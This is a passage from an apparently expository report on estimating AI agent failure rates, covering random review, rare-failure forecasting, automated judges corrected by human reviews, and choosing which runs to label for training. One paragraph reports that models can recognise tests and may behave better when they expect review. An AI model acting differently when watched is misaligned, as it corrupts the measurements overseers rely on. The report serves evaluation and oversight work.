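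The correlation can be much stronger when repeated observations concern the same item. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same AI model gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

The retailer can avoid most of this loss by drawing runs individually from the whole week, rather than picking teams or hours and reading several runs from each. The usual interval is then valid for that week, however clustered the failures are, but it isn't valid as a forecast. If half of the week's failures came from one afternoon when the returns policy page was out of date, next week's rate could be half as high.

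Clustering also lowers the 95% chance of detection. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 50 chance of occurring in any given week, and affects 500 cases when it does. On average it affects 1 case in 10,000, and if those cases were spread evenly, 30 weeks of reviews should be enough to find one. But there is only a 45% chance that an affected week occurs during those 30 weeks. If one does, that week's 1,000 reviews will almost certainly include an example. The retailer's main problem would be how long it has been reviewing cases, which it can't fix by hiring more reviewers.

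### When an old sample stops applying

The failure rate can change even if the agent doesn't. If large refunds rose from 2% to 10% of cases after Christmas, the overall rate in the example would rise from 1.08% to 1.4%. The retailer could predict this by reweighting its old results, but only for kinds of cases it has already sampled.

A sample of the wrong tasks can be badly misleading. In Vaid's networks, the cheating rate reached 30% on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second. Someone who had seen only the second problem could use the rule of three to put the cheating rate below 0.1%.

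A new version of the agent is a bigger change, because earlier reviews no longer describe the agent in use. Williams and colleagues estimated how often successive ChatGPT models produced different kinds of disallowed content. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, hateful content rose from 11 to 38 cases per 100,000 responses, while help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35 to 20. Rates also drifted while a single model was in use. For a typical category, this drift was larger than the change from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI updated the models' instructions.

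If the retailer updates its agent every four weeks, it can collect only 4,000 reviews of each version. Even if reviewers find no failures, the failure rate could be as high as 0.075%, or 75 cases a week. To reach the 30,000 reviews it needs for a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 cases, the retailer would have to combine reviews from several versions. That may be reasonable if only the agent's greeting has changed slightly, but not if the underlying model has changed.

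### Keeping the sample unpredictable

A random sample represents the other runs only if the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone will review its work. Models can often tell a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would make its measured failure rate too low.

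The safest approach is to select live runs at random after they have finished, so that nothing in a run can reveal whether it will be reviewed. Reviewing the first 1,000 cases each Monday would be easier, but Monday's customers may differ from Saturday's. Staff who know the schedule could also keep difficult cases out of the sample or postpone a risky update until Tuesday.

### Estimating failures too rare to find

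Several research groups have tried to estimate failure rates that are too low for ordinary sampling. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from near misses. A query that got a safe response may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one, and they measure this chance for every query in a test set. They convert the chances into scores and fit a straight line to the ten highest:

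ln(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b

Extending the line lets reviewers forecast the risk of the riskiest query in a much larger set. In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. That is accurate enough to tell a remote danger from a likely one, but too rough to tell 10 bad cases a week from 50.

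The forecast also assumes that the large set contains the same mix of queries as the small one. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast can be far too low when the small set lacks a rare, risky kind of query. They tested eleven language models on real user messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models.

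A second approach makes failures more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate, as the retailer does when it reviews large refunds more often. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe and sampled its responses. If the altered model was 100 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful response, they counted that response as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000. They generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

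However, each estimate applies only to the exact wording of one query. In one example, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised a model's chance of a harmful response from less than one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one customer's message may therefore not apply when another customer asks the same thing in different words.

Reichherzer and colleagues use the difference between a model before and after safety training to push the model back towards its state before that training, and beyond it, until failures are common enough to count. They then extrapolate to the trained model. With about 1,000 labelled attempts, plus a scan that needed no labels, the method could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. Pernice and Aranguri had earlier used a similar mixture of a model and a less safe variant in *Predicting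 rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*.

These ways of amplifying failures all require access to the model's internal workings or its exact word probabilities, which a retailer using a commercial model may not have. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) need only the model's responses, as few as 200 of them. But they generate their prompts artificially and caution that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often a failure occurs in real use.

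Williams and colleagues tested what is probably the most practical method for the retailer. They took the beginnings of real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next response, and used automated graders to count failures before release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate later measured in use. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulation didn't match the real system closely enough. Overall, the forecasts for that model were no better than assuming that rates hadn't changed since the previous version, but they were better for most behaviours whose rates had changed substantially.

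The retailer could replay last month's cases in a test system whenever it updates the agent, to get a first estimate before any new reviews come in. It would still need random human review, because most of these methods measure only failures that somebody has already defined, and a person reading an ordinary run may notice other kinds.

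## How should a budget be split between people and automated judges?

A team can measure a failure rate cheaply by having an automated judge rate many runs and people review a small random share of them. Human review will still use most of the budget. The savings over human review alone depend mainly on the judge's accuracy.

### How accurate judges are on agent runs

*OSReward* (Sun and colleagues, released July 2026) tested 27 models as judges on the 1,019 computer and phone runs that people had labelled, 57% of them as failures. Each model received the agent's written reasoning and actions, along with the last five screenshots, and classified the task as a success or a failure. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, matching the human label on 89.7% of runs, while the weakest model matched it on 69.4%.

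The benchmark includes a subset of 284 hard runs, mostly ones the human annotators disagreed about. The best score fell to 69.7% on these runs, and the average fell to 52%. About 70% of the hard runs were failures, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have done about as well as the best model.

In two thirds of their errors, the judges accepted a task the agent hadn't finished. They relied heavily on the agent's account. When the researchers removed the text and left only the screenshots, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points and 23% of verdicts changed. Showing different screenshots made almost no difference to accuracy. The judges are therefore likely to accept a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success.

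A second benchmark, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, August 2026), covers only phone agents. It combined six judging methods with five models and tested them on 931 runs. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The top score came from a simple method in which Gemini 3 Flash looked at 48 screenshots spread over the whole run. More elaborate methods were not consistently better.

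Whether a judge is too lenient or too strict can depend on the model it uses. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 errors were successful runs that the judge rejected, often because it focused on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of 78 errors were failed runs that the judge accepted, for example where the agent had overlooked a condition such as "nearest" in a request for a parking lot. A team therefore has to measure its own judge's bias, and do so again when it changes the judge's model.

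By a rough estimate, the best judges were nearly as accurate as one person reading alone, and stronger models have come out since. Pairs of annotators agreed on 83% of runs in *OSReward* and 88% in the phone benchmark. If two annotators make mistakes independently, these figures imply that each is right about 91% and 94% of the time, respectively.

Even so, 90% accuracy is poor when failures are rare. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88.9% of the failed runs and wrongly rejected 8.9% of the successful ones. At those rates, a judge reading the retailer's 100,000 weekly runs would flag about 1,780 of the 2,000 bad runs and 8,720 good ones. This would greatly help reviewers find faults, since 1,000 flagged runs would include about 170 bad ones, compared with 20 in a random 1,000. But the share of runs flagged would be useless as an estimate of the failure rate, because it would be 10.5% when the true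 rate is 2%.

Judges' errors also damage training. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent four times, changing only the source of the reward. The agent succeeded on 55% of the easier tasks when a program checked its results during training, and on 40% to 45% when one of three automated judges did. Of those three agents, the one trained with the most accurate judge did best.

### Correcting the judge with human reviews

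The retailer can correct for the judge's bias. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) builds on prediction-powered inference, in which a cheap rater scores every item and an expensive rater checks some of them.

Suppose the retailer's agent starts to handle claims for damaged parcels, which are harder than ordinary refunds, and gets about 20% of them wrong. The judge rates 10,000 of these runs and fails 1,700, or 17%. Reviewers read a random 400 of them and find 14 bad runs that the judge passed and 2 good runs that it failed. The judge has undercounted failures by a net 12 in 400, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 20%.

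In general:

estimate = average over all judged runs of [G + (H − G) × R / p]

G is the judge's verdict, which is 1 for a failure, 0 for an acceptable run, or a probability in between. H is the human verdict. R is 1 if a person reviewed the run and 0 otherwise, and p is the chance of that review. Dividing by p weights each correction by the number of runs it represents, which is 25 when p is 4%.

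The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, because the reviewers' corrections cancel out that bias. These corrections don't account for the reviewers' own mistakes, so if reviewers miss 40% of bad runs, the retailer still needs to correct for that with planted faults.

A bad judge makes the estimate noisier. With T judged runs, its variance (the square of the standard error) is:

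variance = (V − M + M/p) / T

V is the variance of the human verdicts. For a 20% failure rate, it is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. M is the judge's mean squared error, the average of (H − G)². For pass-or-fail verdicts, M is the share the judge gets wrong, here 16 in 400, or 0.04.

A larger p makes the correction more precise, but it leaves less money for judging more runs. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the cheapest balance is:

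p = √[(judge cost / human cost) × M / (V − M)]

If a judge's verdict costs $0.10 and a human review costs $20, then p, the share of judged runs that people also review, is √(0.005 × 0.04 / 0.12), or about 4%. For each run it judges, the retailer spends 10 cents on the judge and an average of 82 cents on human review, so human review takes 89% of the budget.

Reviewing 1,000 claims by hand would cost $20,000 and give a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. The combined method reaches the same precision for $6,300, a little under a third of the price, using 6,900 automatically judged runs and 281 human reviews.

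There is a point at which the judge stops being worth using. People should review every run in the sample if:

M ≥ V × human cost / (human cost + judge cost)

For the retailer, this means an M of at least 99.5% of V. The threshold makes sense because a judge that gave every run the average failure rate without reading it would have an error of V, and a real judge has to have a lower error than that.

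The savings shrink quickly as the judge gets worse. These figures are for the same claims and prices:

| Verdicts the judge gets wrong | Share of judged runs that people review | Cost compared with human review alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 31% |
| 10% | 9% | 70% |
| 15% | 27% | 97% |
| 16% or more | 100% | 100% |

The best judge in *OSReward* was wrong about 10% of the time, so the second row may be more realistic than the first. The retailer can lower the cost in that row by turning the judge's verdicts into calibrated probabilities. If the judge correctly classifies 90% of good claims and 90% of bad ones, then 69% of the claims it fails are bad, along with 3% of those it passes. Using 0.69 and 0.03 for G instead of 1 and 0 lowers M from 0.10 to 0.075, and the cost falls from 70% to 54% of the cost of human review alone.

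The retailer needs some human labels before it starts, to calibrate the judge and estimate M and V. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried both labelling the first 200 examples in full and taking the figures from a related dataset. The second method worked better when such a dataset existed, so last month's reviews would be a sensible starting point if the agent and the claims haven't changed much.

### What happens as judges get cheaper

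In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the price of an equally good judge fell that fast, the retailer's cheapest way to match 1,000 human reviews of damage claims would change as follows:

| | Now | In one year | In two years |
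|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's price per run | $0.10 | $0.008 | $0.0006 |
| Runs judged | 6,900 | 22,800 | 80,400 |
| Share of those that people review | 4.1% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Human reviews | 281 | 258 | 252 |
| People's share of the spending | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Total cost | $6,300 | $5,350 | $5,100 |

The number of human reviews hardly changes, so people review a smaller share of the judged runs but account for a larger share of the spending. Even with a free judge and unlimited runs, the retailer would need 250 reviews (M/V times the original 1,000) to measure the judge's errors.

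Once a judge is cheap, making it more accurate saves more than making it cheaper. Judging all of *OSReward* with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100, or 10 cents a run. Sun and colleagues found that a judge costing 42 times less was only about 3 percentage points less accurate on the full benchmark. On the damage claims, however, the total cost would be 82% of the cost of human review alone with the cheaper judge, compared with 70% with the more expensive one. The judge's price matters much more for training the agent, which may take millions of verdicts, most of them without human review.

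### Why rare failures defeat the method

If the agent fails on only 1% of runs, V is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. A judge that gets 4% of verdicts wrong has an M of 0.04, about four times as large. Its raw verdicts are worse than guessing the average rate for every run, so under the formula the retailer should ignore them and have people review the whole sample. The retailer's ordinary refund cases have the same problem, since a 2% failure rate gives a V of 0.0196.

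Calibration helps only a little. Suppose this judge catches 80% of the bad runs and the rest of its errors are false alarms. Then only 17% of the runs it flags are bad, as are 0.2% of the runs it doesn't flag. Using those probabilities for G lowers M to 0.0086, just under V, and the method saves about 8%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) argue in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. For example, if the retailer's agent fails on 2% of runs and the judge is wrong about 2%, the best case is that the judge catches every failure and wrongly flags an equal number of good runs. Half of its flags are then false, and the retailer still needs 51% as many human labels as it would without the judge. If the judge is wrong about 10% of runs, it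 can reduce the number of labels by at most 15%, even if it never misses a failure.

A judge with fixed accuracy becomes less useful for measurement as the agent's failure rate falls, which weakens the case for replacing human reviewers with judges as agents improve.

### Letting the judge choose which runs people read

These limits apply when people review a plain random sample. The retailer can do better if it also uses the judge to decide which runs people read, as long as every run has a known chance of selection.

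Angelopoulos and colleagues also derived the best rule for choosing which runs people review. The chance of review should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that kind of run, and people should review every run above a certain level of uncertainty. For the agent with a 1% failure rate, people would review 74% of flagged runs and 9% of the others. A budget of $20,000 would then pay for about 8,000 judged runs and 960 human reviews, with a margin of error of 0.39 percentage points. Spending it all on random human review would give a margin of 0.62 points, and reaching 0.39 with random human review alone would take a total budget of about $49,000.

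About 690 of the 960 reviews still go to runs that the judge passed. Flagged runs are much more likely to be bad, but there are few of them, and a small rate of missed failures among the passed runs can add up.

The evidence for such savings is encouraging but thin. In their main test, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often people on the Chatbot Arena website would prefer GPT-4 to Claude 2.1. Their method needed about 40% of the usual budget to reduce the typical error to 5 percentage points. However, the expensive rater was an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a smaller model. The method also helped in a test with human labels on whether cited documents supported a system's answers. There, choosing cases by uncertainty was only slightly better than reviewing a fixed random share, because the judge's stated uncertainty varied little.

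A simpler design may give most of the benefit. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sorted items into ten groups by judge score, had people label the same proportion of each group, and averaged the human labels, weighting by group size. The scores affect only which items people see, so there is no correction formula to fit. They tested this on three collections of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems, with people labelling a quarter of the items.

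Sampling without the score groups gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher on the preference data, and the difference was usually larger for the question-answering systems. With the groups, the best possible fixed linear correction reduced the remaining error by only 1.00% to 5.27%. Liu and colleagues calculated that figure using every human label. In practice a team has to estimate the correction from its sample, which sometimes made the results slightly worse. Grouping and correcting use the same information in the scores, so a team that has done one gains little from the other.

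Labelling some groups more heavily than others was riskier. When Liu and colleagues set the number of labels by the judge's own uncertainty, the change in error for the question-answering systems ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In one of the bad cases, the judge was almost certain that every answer in its top group was good, so the rule cut that group from 25 labels to 5, although people approved of only 77% of its answers.

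The retailer could safely review the same proportion of flagged and unflagged runs, but with a 1% failure rate this would reduce the variance by only about 13%. Reviewing flagged runs at a higher rate could reduce it much more, provided the judge isn't confidently wrong about the unflagged ones. A fair compromise is to oversample flagged runs but keep more than half of the reviews for unflagged runs, and to increase that share if reviewers find more missed failures than expected.

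### A cost test before relying on a judge

Some teams use human labels only to measure the judge's error rates, then let the judge's corrected verdicts supply the estimate. The correction is the one the retailer applied to its reviewers, with the judge in their place. In October 2026, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, worked out when this is cheaper than having people label a random sample. With f as the failure rate, the condition is:

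(√A + √(D × judge cost / human cost))² < f × (1 − f)

A measures the noise from estimating the judge's error rates and D the noise from judging a limited number of runs. If the judge accepts a share a of good runs, a share b of bad runs and a share q of all runs, then:

A = [(1 − f) × √(a(1 − a)) + f × √(b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

D = q(1 − q) / (a − b)²

Both grow rapidly when a and b are close, so a judge has to separate good work from bad, and high accuracy alone isn't enough. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 81% of the questions in the main test, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been 81% accurate but useless. Claude Sonnet 5 judged those answers with 84% accuracy, and using it would have required four times as many human labels as using no judge.

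Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which made 56 pairings. Only 6 pairings reduced the number of human labels needed on a text benchmark, and none did on a benchmark with images. In those 6, using the judge saved money if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. At $20 a review, the retailer would save money with five of the six pairings.

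These were not agent runs, but the condition is easy to apply to them. For a 2% failure rate and a judge with Claude Opus 4.8's error rates on *OSReward*, A is 0.127 and f × (1 − f) is 0.0196. Even if the judge were free, the retailer would need more than six times as many human labels as it would with random review alone. It would also need enough bad runs to measure how often the judge accepts them. Finding 100 by random review would take about 5,000 reviews, which the condition does not count.

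The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues is safer for this purpose because people review a random sample of the agent's work. If the judge turns out to be poor, the retailer can drop it and still have an estimate from their reviews.

### Sending disputed runs to a person

To catch faults, many teams would rather have a rule for deciding which runs need human review. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, September 2026) describes one in detail, as part of a benchmark that tests whether agents keep to a company's policies over long conversations.

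Software first checks what can be established from the record, such as whether the agent shared a restricted file. AI judges then answer narrow questions that can't be settled that way, such as whether a refusal was justified, and the system rejects any answer that doesn't cite evidence. A run goes to a person if the judges reach materially different conclusions, if their confidence is below a threshold, or if the evidence supports more than one reading. The reviewer receives the disputed part of the conversation, the relevant policy, the state of the system before and after, and the judges' conclusions.

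This saves reading time, but reviewers should still record their own verdict before they see the judges' conclusions.

Judges may also disagree on too many runs for people to review. Sun and colleagues built a training set from AI verdicts, keeping only runs on which strong judges were nearly unanimous, and this removed about 15%. If the retailer's judges disagreed on 15% of its runs, reviewing them all would cost $300,000 a week. The retailer would have to review fewer, perhaps only disputed refunds above a certain amount.

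Runs on which judges agree are the larger worry, because judges, like human reviewers, tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each miss 11% of the retailer's 2,000 bad runs. If their misses were unrelated, both would pass about 24 of the same bad runs. If they missed exactly the same runs, both would pass 220, and the rule would send none of those to a person. In *OSReward*, a majority vote of the top three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone.

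Requiring more automated judges to agree lets fewer bad runs through but leaves more runs for people to review. Wang and colleagues used six judging methods and found that 90% of the runs accepted by at least three were real successes. Requiring five votes raised this to 95%, but the share of successful runs accepted fell from 93% to 67%.

The retailer therefore needs to review a random sample of the runs its judges agree on, as Pan and colleagues found some deployments do with high-confidence cases. Suppose it reviews all 600 of the week's disputed large refunds and a random 400 of the other 99,400 runs. It can still estimate the overall failure rate by weighting each group by its share of all runs. The margin of error for a 2% failure rate is about 1.4 percentage points with 400 random reviews, compared with 0.9 if all 1,000 reviews were random, so the retailer gives up some precision to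 catch more of the costly mistakes.

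## Which runs teach the agent most when a person reviews them?

A review is most useful for training when the reward model can't predict the reviewer's judgement and that judgement would change what the agent does. Many runs don't meet both conditions. If the retailer's agent has correctly tracked thousands of parcels, the reward model already predicts approval, so another approval adds almost nothing. The reward model may be unable to predict which of two polite greetings a reviewer would prefer, but the answer wouldn't affect decisions such as who gets a refund.

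Researchers have proposed many selection rules for active learning, the search for the most useful labels. Results published in 2026 conflict on whether these rules beat choosing at random.

### What makes a comparison informative

In the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the person prefers the first run. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so a comparison at 50% gives about 25 times as much information as one at 99%. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, liken a comparison with an obvious winner to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

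When a reward model predicts a 50% chance that one run is better than another, the runs may be equally good, or the model may have seen too little to tell. An ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting points, helps distinguish these cases. If every member predicts 50%, the runs are probably about equal and a label would add little. If half the members predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the existing labels support opposite conclusions, and a reviewer can help decide between them.

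Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that people should label pairs of runs where the answer could change the ranking, even if the reward model is more uncertain about other pairs. Suppose the model puts run A between 3 and 9 points ahead of run B, and run C somewhere between 1 point behind run D and 1 point ahead. The first range is three times as wide, but A wins anywhere within it, so only a label on the second pair could change the ranking. Many older rules for choosing pairs are based only on the width of the range, so they would select the first.

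How much a model learns also depends on which cases are chosen. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) studied DPO, a training method that needs no separate reward model. They generated several responses to each prompt, used an existing reward model to predict which response in each pair people would prefer, and measured how much these predictions varied. They proved that a prompt's largest possible training update shrinks with the cube root of this variance, so a prompt with an eighth of the variance can produce at most half the update, other things being equal.

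In one experiment, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance worked better than training on the whole dataset. For the retailer, routine tracking questions would probably have low variance, while a refund request made one day after the 30-day returns period might produce runs that differ widely from each other.

Choosing toss-ups and choosing for high variance suit different kinds of training, though the two rules seem to conflict because variance is highest when many pairs have a clear winner. A reward model learns little from an answer it could have predicted, but DPO can use a clear difference to push the agent towards the better behaviour. A team therefore needs to know whether its labels will train a reward model or the agent itself before it chooses a selection rule.

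### Choosing a varied batch

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) uses disagreement among 100 small networks to choose which pairs of responses to label. The networks are attached to one large reward model and add less than 5% to its size. The language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, giving 120 possible pairs, and each network predicts which response in a pair a person would prefer. The software requests a label for the pair on which the predictions vary most, then updates the networks.

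One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The networks disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral." A reviewer's choice would be more useful for the second pair.

A rule that scores each pair separately can still waste a batch on near-duplicates. If the reward model is unsure about late refunds for shoes, for example, 50 of the week's comparisons could be about late refunds for shoes. Shen and colleagues avoid this with D-optimal design, a method from the statistics of planning experiments. They describe each response by a list of numerical features from the reward model's last layer, then score the batch as a whole:

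batch score = determinant of the sum of [p × (1 − p) × d × dᵀ]

Here d is the list of differences between the two responses' features, and d × dᵀ is a matrix built from it. The determinant is large only when the comparisons cover many different directions. Suppose the two features are tone and policy accuracy. Two toss-ups between runs that differ only in tone score 0, because they give no information about accuracy. Replacing one with a toss-up between runs that differ only in accuracy raises the score to 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625, if each difference is 1. The p × (1 − p) term gives less weight to pairs that differ so much that the winner is obvious.

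*Active Reward Modeling* (ICML 2025) compared eight rules for choosing which pairs of responses to label, using three language models, two datasets and labels from existing reward models. Two versions of D-optimal design gave the best and most stable results. Both did better with small batches and frequent retraining, while the other rules showed no clear trend. In most tests, labels were also more useful when the two responses came from different prompts.

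### Correcting the labels an AI probably got wrong

A team with an automated judge already has a cheap label for every run, so it could use people only to correct the judge's mistakes. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a way to find them:

1. A language model labels every comparison.
2. The team trains a reward model on those labels.
3. The software ranks the comparisons by how strongly the reward model agrees with the label it was trained on. Strong agreement suggests an easy case that the AI labelled correctly. Disagreement suggests a hard case or a mistake.
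4. The software reverses the labels with the very strongest disagreement, and people label the next group.
5. The team trains a new reward model on the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, leaving out many doubtful ones. It repeats each human label several times so that the AI labels don't swamp it.
6. The team ranks the comparisons again and repeats the process.

On a dataset of conversations with an assistant, GPT-4o's labels matched human preferences 74.7% of the time. After people had labelled 6% of the data, the reward model matched them 89.6% of the time. Xu and colleagues used such reward models to relabel two full datasets and trained language models on the results. An AI judge then compared each model's responses with those of a model without preference training.

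| Labels used for training | Win rate, assistant conversations | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with a random 6% or 7% from people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with a targeted 6% or 7% from people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

A few human labels beat a full set. Xu and colleagues think this is because human labels contain mistakes too, and their method filters out many doubtful examples. In a separate test, five rounds of targeted labels raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% with filtering and repetition, but only to 75.8% without them. The random alternative seems to have simply mixed human and AI labels, so we can't credit the whole advantage to choosing the right comparisons.

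The method also relies on the AI's mistakes looking unusual. If the retailer's judge accepts almost every run that ends with a confident claim of success, the reward model will learn that habit and its predictions will match the wrong labels, which the software would then treat as trustworthy. Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample of the trusted labels, less than 0.1% of the data, to detect a serious mismatch. For 100,000 runs, that is fewer than 100 checks, enough to expose a judge that is badly wrong but not one that misses a rare fault, so the retailer should check more.

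### Fresh labels or clever selection?

The most striking result in favour of active learning comes from Asghari and colleagues. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their best method matched conventional training on 200,000. They tested four procedures on a language model with 9 billion parameters:

| Procedure | When the labels are collected | Which pair gets a label |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | All at the start, from the original model's responses | Random |
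| Periodic | 25,600 at a time, from the latest model's responses | Random |
| Online | 64 at a time, with training after every batch | Random |
| Information-directed | 64 at a time, with training after every batch | The pair with most disagreement |

The tenfold saving comes from comparing the first procedure with the last, so it combines the benefits of fresh labels and targeting. Online training with random pairs already did much better than offline training. Targeting improved results further, and we can attribute this gain mainly to the choice of pairs because the rest of the procedure stayed nearly the same.

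Fresh labels account for only part of the online improvement. Earlier online methods tended to collapse after a while, and the researchers prevented this by adding a small positive amount to every training signal. They also used the updated reward model to train on extra, unlabelled responses.

A reward model, rather than people, made the comparisons and also scored the finished models. It was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Its choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the reward models trained on those choices assume the same formula. Real reviewers follow the formula less closely, so the saving could be smaller with them.

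The paper also predicts a 1,000-fold reduction in labels, with a million achieving the same result as a billion. This prediction extrapolates the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used, so a small error in the curve's shape could change the estimate enormously.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported almost no benefit from active selection over random selection. They trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions. Both methods used fresh responses from the current model, so the experiment tested only the effect of selection. Neither method was consistently better, and random selection sometimes won by a wide margin. When GPT-5-mini supplied the labels for harmlessness, one small model beat its starting version 85% of the time after random selection and 66% after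 active selection.

The clearest benefit of targeting was stability. In one harmlessness test, a 2-billion-parameter model lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on standard ability tests with random selection, but almost nothing with targeted selection. That loss varied widely across the three training runs, so targeting may have helped by preventing an occasional collapse. The gap between random and targeted selection was much smaller for stronger models.

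The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results:

| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Reinforcement learning with a continually updated reward model | Online DPO, with no trained reward model |
| Selection rule | Most disagreement within an ensemble | Prompts with the most uncertain responses, then pairs with the largest predicted difference |
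| Size of trained model | 9 billion parameters | 1.7 to 7 billion |
| Source of labels | One large reward model | Several reward models and GPT-5 models |
| Main comparison | Offline training on old responses | Random selection from fresh responses |

The selection rule is probably an important difference. The second step of Oh and colleagues' rule favours pairs that the model separates most confidently. This resembles the maximum difference rule, which D-optimal design beat in Shen and colleagues' tests. Guo and colleagues also got better results from preference variance than from choosing large reward gaps. Oh and colleagues' negative result is therefore good evidence against one popular rule, but weaker evidence against ensembles or D-optimal design, which they didn't test.

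A reward model may also help the agent learn more from each label. In Asghari and colleagues' method, a well-chosen label improves the reward model, which then scores many other responses. In DPO, a label changes the language model mainly through the two responses it compares. Asghari and colleagues also tried online training without a reward model, which did better than offline training but worse than their main method.

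The sizes of the trained models are too similar to explain much, and neither study covers the largest models. Oh and colleagues suggest that strong models already produce such useful responses that random choice is good enough. That may be true, but *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent gains from rewarding a model for producing kinds of response that past comparisons barely cover. This method changes what the model writes instead of choosing among responses it has already written, so the result doesn't settle the disagreement about selection.

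Oh and colleagues also object that targeting is slower, taking 181 seconds per round of labelling and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The extra time matters much less when a person spends 20 minutes reviewing each run than when an AI supplies labels for a fraction of a cent. At an assumed $5 an hour for the processor, the extra 172 seconds would cost about 24 cents, against $20 for one human review. The retailer's main concern should therefore be whether the rule finds better runs.

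### From chat answers to agent runs

The experiments above all used single answers. Agent runs are longer, and much of a run may have nothing to do with its outcome, so averaging uncertainty over the whole run can hide the step that matters. Suppose an agent's uncertainty score is 0.9 at one step out of 30 and 0.1 at every other step. Its average is 0.13, lower than that of a run that scores 0.2 throughout. *Trajectory Risk Aggregation for Critical Episodes in Agentic Reasoning* (2026), a paper on predicting agent failures, found that failures came from such isolated spikes and that taking the maximum score worked better than combining scores additively.

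The most direct test of active learning on agents is from Amazon. Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026), in *SynAct*, choose individual decisions for an expert to examine instead of whole runs. The agent attempts each task eight times, and software looks for points where different attempts faced the same situation but took different actions. It then calculates how much the action reveals about the final outcome:

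score = H(outcome) − H(outcome, given the action)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose the retailer's agent tries a refund case eight times in a test system. In four runs it counts the 30 days from delivery and grants the refund, and in the other four it counts from purchase and refuses. The outcome has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing which date the agent used removes all of it, so this decision scores 1. If the agent also opened with "Hello" in half of each group and "Hi" in the other half, the greeting would score 0. A rule based only on how much the agent's actions vary would score the two decisions equally.

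The method doesn't require a known correct outcome, so it can find important decisions even when all eight attempts fail, provided they fail in different ways. An expert studies the selected decisions together and writes a short rule. If the agent later fails a task and another check finds the kind of mistake the rule covers, the agent tries again with the rule in its instructions and its underlying model unchanged.

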